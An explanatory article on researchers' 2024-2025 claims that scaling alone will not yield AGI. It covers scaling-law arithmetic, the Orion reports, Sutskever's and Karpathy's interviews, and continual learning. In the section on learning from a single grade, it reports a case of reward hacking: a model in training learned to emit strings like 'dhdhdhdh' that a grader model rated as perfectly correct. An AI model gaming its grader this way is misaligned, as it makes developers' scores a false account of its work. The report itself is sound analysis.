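# Frontier researchers' statements in 2024 and 2025 that AGI needs new ideas beyond scaling

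## What scaling means and what it is said to lack

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. For years developers improved these models mostly by scaling, which means giving them more adjustable numbers, more text to learn from and more computing. Between November 2024 and December 2025, several of the researchers who had built the models said in public that scaling would not by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the mental work people do. The gaps they named most often were in learning after release, coping with unfamiliar tasks and learning from few examples.

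Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, granted in a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but doubted that it would transform everything. That claim is hard to judge without knowing what would grow a hundredfold and what such growth has been shown to achieve.

### From pretraining to use

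The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a model. They begin with a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, most of which are weights. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

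Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Mathematics and code suit this well because a program can check the answer.

Once the company releases the model, nothing a user types changes its weights. Providers do update their models, but *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes those updates as made centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. There are exceptions in research. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model adjusts its own weights. However, the test only required the model to repair a broken version of itself, which is a narrower task than learning a job.

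### The scaling law

Scaling won so much trust because its returns were predictable. The formula that people usually have in mind comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, the smallest with about 70 million parameters and the largest with over 16 billion, and fitted one equation to the results:

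L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error that rises as the model gives lower probability to the tokens that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

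As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a hundredfold increase in computing allows ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Ten times the parameters shrinks the second term to about 46% of its value (a factor of 10^−0.34), and ten times the data shrinks the third to about 52% (a factor of 10^−0.28). The table shows this calculation for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings.

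| | Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 100 times the computing: 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Loss, L | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Training with 100 times as much computation halves the part of the loss that training can remove, which lowers total loss by about 6%. The average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%, while a perfect predictor would reach 18%. Another hundredfold increase would halve the remaining removable loss, so the improvement would be half as large. It would also require 140 trillion tokens, and there was a separate dispute over whether that much usable text exists.

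Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected these numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colors of a published chart and found that the original fit did not match them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the mismatch worse. Their own values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these, the hundredfold rise leaves 45% of the size penalty and 43% of the data penalty, so returns are still diminishing but dependable. *Skaling* (2026) still uses the formula as its baseline. On one full set of training runs, the old equation accounts for 99.5% of the variation and the proposed replacement for 99.8%.

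Even this law came partly from a new idea about how to scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. The resulting rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now use far more tokens per parameter because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

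Spending more money moves a developer along the curve this equation describes, while "new ideas" might mean better methods that change the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues urged future work to raise the two exponents. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.28, ten times the data would reduce the data penalty to 32% of its original size rather than 52%.

### Why lower error does not tell us which abilities appear

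Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the same drop of 0.1 might come from slightly better guesses about commas and surnames or from a new ability to do long division.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined how performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as loss fell. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others, the models got worse, got better and then worse, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. On one question-answering task, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training dataset looked better.

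Loss is still useful. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the same irregularities but also cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have matching abilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even when their size or design differs. Sutskever describes pretraining as having made models better at everything more or less uniformly. Both observations are consistent with the 39%. Lower loss usually goes with a more capable model overall, but developers cannot tell from a loss forecast when or whether a given skill will appear, or at what loss a model becomes an AGI.

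### Three things called scaling

Besides pretraining, developers scale reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which is the computing a model uses while it works on a question.

The computing used for RL has grown quickly from a small base. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 chip-hours on RL for its model R1-Zero, less than 4% of what pretraining had taken. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL computing rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The paper's experiments used over 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and produced a curve shaped differently from pretraining's. The share of problems solved climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off below a ceiling. In a typical curve of this form, with an exponent of 1, nine times the computing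 needed for half the possible gain yields 90% of it, and ten times that amount yields only about 99%.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe and the starting model. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the network's last layer at higher precision, and a larger pretrained model also raised it. Many training runs never get near the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simpler rule fits well before that stage, with each doubling of computing improving performance by about the same amount. Forecasts from that rule were reliable up to about twice the computing in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. That is a much shorter range than the many orders of magnitude covered in pretraining.

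Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, without changing its weights. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps use more compute. The safety report gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube", while one that first considered pencils and candles reached the answer, a coffee bean. Developers use RL to teach models to reason this way, so RL and test-time compute tend to scale together.

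"Scaling is over" can therefore be true of one kind of scaling and false of another. If usable text runs short, pretraining may slow while RL continues to produce gains. An RL recipe may also reach a limit that a larger pretrained model would raise. According to the safety report, gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Sutskever later clarified that he expected current methods to keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing in the end (The Decoder, 2025).

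### What the models are said to lack

Generalization means performing well on tasks that differ from those in training. Sutskever compares two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever says today's models are like the first student, but even more so. He thinks the most fundamental problem is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

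Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or per hour of experience. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may partly explain this, since it gave people good eyesight and a sense of movement. Sutskever accepts this explanation for driving but doubts that it accounts for how well people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

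Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from experience after deployment, without losing old ones. Sutskever imagines an eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to learn programming or medicine on the job. Keeping old knowledge and skills is much of the difficulty, because training a network on something new can overwrite what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) lists the field's two main aims as avoiding such forgetting and letting old knowledge help with new tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats never taking in a new fact as a failure of learning, and taking it in but later losing it as a failure of memory.

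A system could have any of these abilities without the others. A delivery robot that masters a route after two trips but gets lost when the road changes is sample-efficient but generalizes badly. Another robot might add to its skills every night and forget nothing, yet need 50,000 trips to learn each new route. A third might handle any unfamiliar town on the first attempt but be no better at it a year later, because it learned nothing from its experience. Still, the speakers tended to see the abilities as connected. Patel treated sample efficiency and something close to continual learning as two questions within the larger puzzle of generalization, and suggested that they might be related. But a method that supplied one ability would not automatically supply the rest, so a forecast about "the missing piece" needs to specify which ability it means.

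### Context windows and stored notes

A chatbot can learn within a conversation, remembering what the user told it ten minutes ago, through its context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes every call to a model as starting from scratch, with the window as the only new information available. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the window was 128,000 tokens, or about half a million characters, roughly the length of a novel. A model can quickly pick up a new word or a house style from the window, sometimes from one example, but it loses what it learned once the text drops out of the window.

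*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) illustrates the difference with an experiment. The researchers train a model on 20 facts, one after another, each time updating the weights left by the previous fact. They then ask about the facts without including them in the prompt, so that any correct answer has to come from the weights, and check whether the early facts survive the later ones. For comparison, they give the original, unchanged model the relevant fact in its prompt.

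Stored notes lie between the two. Software around the model saves text to a file or database and puts the relevant parts back into the window when they seem useful. Such notes can last for years, and they can help. *Learning on the Job*, a paper of July 2026, gave models with frozen weights a store built from feedback on their earlier work. On one task, Mistral Large failed all four attempts without the store and succeeded in three of four with it. On several other tasks, the store made no difference.

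Whether this counts as continual learning is disputed. The subtitle of *Learning on the Job* uses the term, but *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores models against a list of human mental abilities, put the models of its time near 0% on long-term memory storage and treated huge context windows and outside search as workarounds that hide the gap. A fair test would cover skills as well as facts. A note can tell an apprentice which valve to close, but it is less clear that any number of notes can match ten years of experience with boilers. If notes and long context windows are enough in practice, frozen weights matter much less than the speakers of 2025 supposed.

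Two questions remain. Were those speakers right that scaling, in whichever sense they meant, would fall short of AGI without new ideas? And why did they say so when they did, given that many of them were running or founding companies with a stake in the answer?

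## The claim of late 2024 that pretraining was running out

Doubts about scaling up pretraining reached the public within a single week of November 2024, mostly through anonymous leaks to reporters. A month later, Sutskever made an argument in a conference talk that outsiders could check.

### The Orion report

On November 9 the technology news site The Information published an article by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati about Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing as its next flagship. They wrote that ChatGPT's audience was growing rapidly but the language models behind it appeared to be improving more slowly. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that Orion would likely be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it was better than its predecessors, but called the gain "far smaller compared with the jump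 between GPT-3 and GPT-4". One of them said it was better at language tasks but might not outperform earlier models at tasks such as coding. It might also cost more to run. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely quoted the article's central passages in The Obsolete Newsletter.

OpenAI employees and researchers said data was part of the problem. Earlier models had learned from publicly available websites and books, and developers had "largely squeezed as much out of that type of data as they can", according to a passage reproduced by the Marketing AI Institute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports that OpenAI responded by setting up a Foundations Team under Nick Ryder. OpenAI also trained Orion partly on synthetic data, in this case text written by GPT-4 and o1. One employee saw a risk that Orion would come to resemble the older models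 in some respects.

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is a high standard for comparison, however. Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, quotes Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, who estimates that the step involved roughly a hundredfold increase in computing. The two models were released 33 months apart. Another hundredfold increase would have required up to a million GPUs, the chips used for training, and no known cluster was that large. The increase in computing from GPT-4 to Orion was therefore almost certainly smaller than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

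The scaling law would predict a smaller gain in that case. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, using ten times as much computing as Chinchilla removes about 29% of the loss that training can remove, while using a hundred times as much removes about half. So the employees' accounts don't show whether the law held exactly or failed. They described how good Orion seemed at various tasks, but testing the law would require comparing its measured loss with the loss OpenAI had forecast.

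### Reuters and Bloomberg

Two days later, Reuters published *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024). The article attributes its report of "delays and disappointing outcomes" in the race to outperform GPT-4 to three unnamed people. It also cites a dozen AI scientists, researchers and investors, but for a different claim, that the techniques behind o1 could reshape competition among AI companies. The article lists practical obstacles too. Large training runs cost tens of millions of dollars, hardware fails, power runs short, and researchers may wait months to learn how well a model performs.

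Reuters paraphrased Sutskever, its named source, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had "plateaued". In his directly quoted remarks, he said that the 2010s were the age of scaling, that the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery", and that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." He was still recommending scaling, but of something other than the old recipe. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever predicts a new AI "age of discovery"*, he had made the same point when his new company raised money, complaining that everyone talks about the scaling hypothesis and nobody asks "what are we scaling?" He would not tell Reuters what the right thing was, beyond saying that his company was working on an alternative.

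It is unclear how much he knew about Orion. He had left OpenAI in May, and the model didn't finish its first round of training until September, though he may have seen early results or heard about it from former colleagues.

The September date comes from Bloomberg's report of November 13, which NDTV republished in full. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion had not performed as well as OpenAI wanted and, as of late summer, had fallen short on coding questions it had not been trained on. They attributed the coding trouble partly to a lack of code to train on. They also considered Orion a smaller advance than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This is a harsher verdict than The Information's, because GPT-3.5 was already an improvement on GPT-3. But OpenAI was still putting Orion through post-training, the months of refinement that precede a release.

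Bloomberg reported similar problems at two more companies. Three people said that Google's upcoming version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Two said that Anthropic was having difficulty with Claude 3.5 Opus, which the company had promised for that year. One of them said that the new Opus did better on evaluations than the old one, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

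### What the unnamed insiders could know

People who have tested a model are good sources on whether it exists, whether their managers hoped for more and whether it does poorly on certain tasks. The Orion sources proved accurate on these points. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant it to be GPT-5.

The agreement between news outlets is weaker evidence than it looks, because their sources may have been the same people. Bloomberg had two sources on Orion, Reuters had three on the industry, and The Information cited "some" employees. Testers who found a model disappointing also could not easily tell why. The cause could have been scarce data, unfinished post-training, a badly run experiment, or expectations that no model of that size could have met. Sevilla leaned toward inflated expectations. After talking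 with people at OpenAI and Anthropic, he thought they had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis already.

Accounts of Claude 3.5 Opus differed widely. In December the research firm SemiAnalysis rebutted the gloomy reports in *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024). Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes its central claim, that the model "performed well, with it scaling appropriately". According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic kept Opus in-house because it was more useful for producing synthetic data and for scoring outputs during the training of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later denied that a larger unreleased model had generated training data for Sonnet, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports. His denial weakens SemiAnalysis's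 explanation of why Anthropic held Opus back, but it doesn't settle whether Opus had scaled well.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Booth that the company had not seen "any signs of deviations from scaling laws". This does not necessarily contradict Bloomberg's source, because the spokesperson may have been talking about loss and the source about performance on useful tasks. Lourie and colleagues found that performance on many tasks does not improve smoothly as loss falls, so a model's loss can match the scaling law's prediction while its performance on useful tasks improves less than its developers hoped.

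### "There is no wall"

Early on November 14, Altman answered in a post, "there is no wall". O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, traces the wall metaphor to a March 2022 article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Marcus replied the same morning that several companies were now seeing the diminishing returns he had warned of, and added, "If I am wrong, where is GPT-5?"

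Altman did not elaborate, so the post could mean several things. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) describes it as an apparent response to the Orion report and notes that in February he had called scaling laws "decided by god". But he could have believed the report and still written the post, because OpenAI had another way to improve its models even if pretraining was yielding smaller gains. On October 31 he had told Reddit users that OpenAI was prioritizing o1 and its successors because it lacked the computing power to launch everything in parallel. Efrati, in a follow-up for The Information, linked that choice to the slower improvement of the GPT models.

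OpenAI's staff made this argument in more detail. One employee wrote on November 10 that there were "now two dimensions of scaling", training time and test time, and that training-time scaling was "absolutely still a thing". Noam Brown, a researcher who worked on o1, had given an example of test-time scaling at a TED conference in October. He said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

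Poker is a favorable case because it has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can work through possible continuations and compare them. We can't infer from the figure how much 20 seconds of thought would help with a legal brief. Brown also conceded that pretraining has limits. Lovely quotes him asking the same audience whether anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and answering that "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down."

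Lovely doubted that the second dimension, test-time compute, escaped this problem of cost. OpenAI had published a chart of o1's scores rising with test-time compute, but the compute axis was logarithmic and the score axis was linear, so a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. OpenAI had also left the amounts of compute off the axis, so readers could not work out how much a given score required. Test-time compute was valuable because early gains on this new curve took relatively little compute, but the new curve flattens too. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Brown called o1 "a new scaling paradigm" that OpenAI was still early in exploiting, but warned against vague hype while "plenty of unsolved research problems remain".

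Amodei defended scaling more carefully than any other head of a laboratory. In a podcast released on the day of the Reuters article, he called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and not laws of the universe. He said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain, and he listed running out of data among the things that could derail progress. Elsewhere he said that he saw no evidence of leveling off but that it "could stop at any time". *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* sets this remark beside the post by Altman, who also defended scaling but, unlike Amodei, did not say what would change his mind.

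### Sutskever's argument at NeurIPS

On December 13 Sutskever spoke in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which was honoring a 2014 paper he had written with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dastin (2024) covered the talk for Reuters in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, and *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* reproduces much of the transcript. Sutskever began by reviewing slides from his talk ten years earlier. On the closing slide, he had claimed that a very big network trained on a very big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. He said this belief had led to the age of pretraining and driven all the progress people now saw.

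He then argued that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Pretraining has relied on computing power and data. Computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, "because we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel, which was created once and which the industry now consumes, and said that "we've achieved peak data".

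The scaling law makes this argument precise. Suppose the supply of text stopped at 14 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the larger of the two models worked out earlier. The data penalty would then stay at 0.086 however large the network became. With the original fitted values, the loss of that model is 1.81, and no increase in size could bring it below about 1.78. More computing would still lower the loss, but by smaller and smaller amounts, until the improvement was practically zero.

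The third premise, that data does not grow, is the most open to challenge. It is literally false, since people write new text every day, but the argument only requires usable text to grow much more slowly than computing power. Whether it does is an empirical question. The argument also assumes that developers will keep getting the same benefit from each token. If they found a way to learn more from the same text, the penalty would shrink without new data. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team later made this argument. In a discussion excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, one speaker foresaw a period of "stacking data efficiency wins", 10% here and 20% there, and thought it foolish to predict walls. Sutskever's conclusion survives this objection, though in a less dramatic form, because a recipe built around scarce data would no longer be pretraining "as we know it".

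He mostly repeated other people's suggestions about what would come next. He mentioned agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and synthetic data, though he said that working out what the term should mean was a big challenge. He also mentioned test-time compute, with o1 as the vivid recent example. He said all of these were good things to try, but he did not claim that any of them would replace pretraining.

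Sutskever drew a comparison with biology. When the brain mass of mammals is plotted against their body mass on logarithmic axes, most species lie along one straight line. Hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, lie along a line with a distinctly different slope. A slope of s means that doubling body mass multiplies brain mass by 2^s, so evolution had found a different way of scaling. Sutskever took this as a precedent for AI.

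This is the same as the distinction between moving along Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling curve and changing its exponents. The comparison with evolution makes it easier to believe that a better curve could exist. But evolution was slow, and the comparison gives no reason to think that researchers will find one soon.

### Three claims that ran together

The coverage often conflated the claims that pretraining was running short of data, that it was yielding less improvement for each dollar, and that it could not lead to AGI.

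In the transcript of his talk, Ilya Sutskever says that data has peaked and that there will be no more, which means that the supply has stopped growing but the existing data is still there. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* instead reports him as saying that "now we've run out" of data. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever predicts the end of AI pre-training*, a repost of a report from The Verge, leaves his qualifier "as we know it" out of its headline, although the article explains that he thought existing data could still take AI further.

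The Orion sources were talking about the second claim, with data as a partial explanation. Here too, later accounts made the claim stronger. An employee had said that Orion might not beat older models at tasks such as coding. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) leaves out coding and describes Orion as "not reliably performing better than GPT-4 itself". The German technology site heise online based its headline *The end of scaling* on the same leak. But gains per dollar shrink under the scaling law even when data is unlimited, so smaller gains don't by themselves show that text has run out. They also don't mean that scaling has ended, because a company can keep paying for smaller gains as long as they are worth more to it than they cost.

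The third claim had supporters, but most of them had no inside knowledge of the new models. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". Her colleague Sasha Luccioni went further in ABS-CBN's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024) and called the pursuit of AGI unrealistic from the start. Those are opinions about the pursuit of AGI as a whole, and a disappointing Orion would be weak evidence for them. Pretraining could stall while some other method reached AGI. Unlimited text and money might also still produce a system that could not learn a job after release, in which case the shortage of data would hardly matter.

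Lovely wrote at the time that the evidence pointed to a plateau in returns to pretraining, not to deep learning as a whole hitting a wall. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Booth that scaling alone might be insufficient because "At every order of magnitude scale up, different innovations have to be found". In his view, developers had needed new ideas all along, and this need did not mean that progress would slow.

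Sutskever told the NeurIPS audience that superintelligence "obviously" lay ahead, and that such systems would reason, act as true agents and understand things from limited data. He declined to say how or when. An audience member asked whether language models could generalize multi-step reasoning to situations unlike their training. Sutskever answered that they could to some degree, and noted that standards for generalization had risen enormously since the days when it meant handling a phrase that was not in the dataset. But he thought that people still generalized much better. This weakness in generalization is distinct from a shortage of text, and more text would not necessarily fix it.

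## Researchers who said in 2025 that better learning must be invented

At NeurIPS in December 2024, Sutskever discussed the weak generalization of language models only when someone in the audience asked about it. A year later it was his main complaint. Between August and December 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Sam Altman, Rafael Rafailov of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind made similar complaints, each describing a kind of learning that models could not yet do. Unlike some other researchers, none of them proposed giving up large neural networks, but they disagreed about how much remained to be invented.

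### High scores and repeated mistakes

Sutskever gave his fullest account to Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, published on November 25. He began by saying he found it confusing that models did very well on hard tests while their effect on the economy lagged far behind. He described a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

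Sutskever said RL might make models too single-minded, though he called this the more whimsical explanation. His other explanation was about how companies choose RL tasks. Developers have little to choose in pretraining because they use nearly all the text they can get. For RL they have to build tasks and ways of scoring them, and Sutskever had heard that every company had teams doing this. He suspected that these teams wanted good scores at launch and so, without quite meaning to, modeled the tasks on well-known tests.

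If a popular test consists of repairing small programs, a team that trains its model on thousands of similar repairs will raise the model's score. Whether the model also becomes a better programmer depends on how well it generalizes. If it generalized well, it would gain broader skill even from narrow practice, and the test would still be a fair measure of its ability. Sutskever's explanation therefore depends on both narrow practice and poor generalization, and he was only guessing about the narrow practice, based on what he had heard.

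Sutskever made the same point by comparing two programming students, one who practiced for 10,000 hours and one who practiced for 100. The first stands for a model whose developers have collected every contest problem they can find and then generated variations. Patel asked what the 100-hour student had been doing before those 100 hours. If the answer is years of varied experience, the comparison supports more and better pretraining. Sutskever replied that such students have the "it" factor, which doesn't explain the difference. But he resisted comparing pretraining to childhood. By the age of 15, he said, a person has taken in a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

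Karpathy described a case of poor generalization in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October interview with Patel. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers the whole process of building a small chatbot. Coding agents kept trying to add a standard component for coordinating eight chips, although he had deliberately replaced it with his own routine. He thought they had been trained on so many internet examples of the usual method that they could not adjust to a different one. They did help with routine code and with a programming language he knew less well. He concluded that models were weak at "code that has never been written before".

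This was one programmer's experience with the models of autumn 2025, so we can't judge from it how badly models generalize overall. But the agents could easily handle coordinating chips when the programmer did it in the usual way, so they failed because the code was unfamiliar rather than because the job was too hard.

### Learning from a single grade

In the simplest form of RL, training uses a single grade for the final answer to adjust each of the thousands of steps that may have led to it. Karpathy called this "terrible" and described it as "sucking supervision through a straw". He imagined a model attempting a mathematics problem 100 times and reaching the right answer in three of them. Training then makes everything in those three attempts more likely, including wrong turns from which the model happened to recover.

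A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information. If three attempts in 100 succeed, it carries about 0.2 bits on average, and training spreads that over everything the model wrote. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had helped.

RL still works because sound steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the misplaced credit tends to cancel out over many attempts. Karpathy agreed that RL was better than earlier training, which could only teach models to imitate people, and that it could find solutions no person would think of. But he objected to how wasteful it was, and expected that fixing this would take "three or four or five more" major changes to the training algorithms.

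Sutskever discussed one possible remedy, the value function, which is a learned estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. In his chess example, a player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. If a program's estimated chance of winning falls from 60% to 25% after a move, training can penalize that move immediately. In mathematics, a model might spend a thousand steps on an approach before judging it hopeless. With a value function, training could penalize the decision to take that approach before the model had produced an answer to grade.

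Patel raised a difficulty from DeepSeek's R1 paper. A model can take such varied paths through a problem that it may be hard to learn how promising each one is, and a programmer with a wrong idea often recovers. Sutskever answered that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning".

Karpathy had already given a more specific reason for doubt, which concerned the second language model that laboratories often use to grade partial work. The model in training learns to produce wrong answers that the grader scores highly. In one case he knew of, the scores for mathematics solutions suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly but ended in "dhdhdhdh". The grader had not been trained on such strings and rated them as certainly correct. Developers can train the grader to reject this string, but the new grader will misjudge others. Karpathy guessed that such training might work for 10 or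 20 steps but not for 1,000. A good value function for open-ended reasoning must therefore stay accurate even as training pushes another network toward outputs that it misjudges.

Sutskever thought people had solved this problem. He said the human value function is very robust, except in cases such as addiction, and that emotions may be part of it. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes emotions as crucial to his theory, but in the interview itself he treated value functions as less important than generalization. He said a model can learn the same things without a value function, "just more slowly".

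That concession matters less for tasks that can be simulated. A program that can play a million simulated games can make up for slow learning with more computing time, but a system that has to learn from rare events, such as the failure of a particular kind of bridge, may never see enough examples to learn that way.

### Do people have a better way to learn?

Sutskever argued that people's advantage lies in how they learn and not in what they know at birth. He found an inherited head start plausible for sight, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years. He said that at five he could probably already recognize cars well enough to drive, although he had seen little of the world outside his parents' home. But he doubted that evolution explains how well people learn recent skills such as mathematics and programming, and he took that ability as a sign that they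 "might have just better machine learning, period".

The argument is too quick, because evolution may have prepared people for skills that programming uses, even though it did not prepare them for programming itself. Programmers plan sequences of actions, use language, keep track of where things are and guess what caused a failure, and people could do all of that long before computers existed. Reading is perhaps a clearer example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet most children learn to read, possibly because they already understand speech and can tell small shapes apart. On this account, people learn a new skill quickly when they can build it from skills they already have.

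The interviews contain evidence for both views. Karpathy pointed out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution can build in a very complicated ability. He also mentioned experiments in which scientists rewired the parts of an animal's brain that handle sight and sound, and the animal still learned. That suggests the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a general learner. Patel added that the human genome, which he put at three gigabytes, is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. So whatever evolution passes on must be compact, and he thought it was closer to a method for acquiring knowledge than to knowledge.

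Some of Sutskever's other remarks count against his argument. He said that evolution had somehow quickly made people care about their social standing, although no sense organ detects it. If evolution can build in something so abstract, it could also have built in abstract aids to reasoning. When Patel asked how teenagers correct their own driving without a teacher, Sutskever answered that they have a value function, which he thought evolution had partly hard-coded through emotion. If so, teenagers learn to drive partly by using an ability that evolved for other purposes, as the rival account predicts.

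The skills that people learn badly may also be evidence about how they learn. Karpathy noted that a language model can memorize a random string after seeing it once or twice, which no person can do. Few people learn to multiply six-digit numbers in their heads. One would expect this unevenness if people learn by reusing old abilities. Someone who believes that people have a general learning method would need another explanation, such as limited working memory.

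If people have a better general method of learning, developers need to discover it, and more text may not help much. If people mostly reuse inherited abilities, pretraining might substitute for the inheritance, and better data could close much of the gap. Karpathy leaned toward this second view when he called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point for other learning. Sutskever's argument establishes that learning from little experience is possible, since people do it, but not that one undiscovered principle explains how. He also acknowledged that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which might make matching them harder than he hoped.

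### Learning after release

Altman had answered the doubts of 2024 by posting that there was no wall. Nine months later, he held a press briefing on GPT-5, which Fortune (2025) dates to August 6, the Wednesday before the launch. He called GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but, according to Windows Central, added that it still lacked something quite important, or many such things. A big one was that it "is not a model that continuously learns as it's deployed". Semafor reports that he did not consider GPT-5 an AGI, although he called it a significant step toward one.

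OpenAI's official definition of AGI does not require such learning. It describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a model with frozen weights could in principle meet it if it had all the necessary skills at release. Altman was applying a more personal standard when he said that learning from new experience "to me feels like AGI". He seems to have relaxed it soon afterward. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) recalls Altman telling him toward the end of 2025 that AGI was poorly defined and that he wished everyone could agree it had already gone by. That would mean AGI did not require continual learning.

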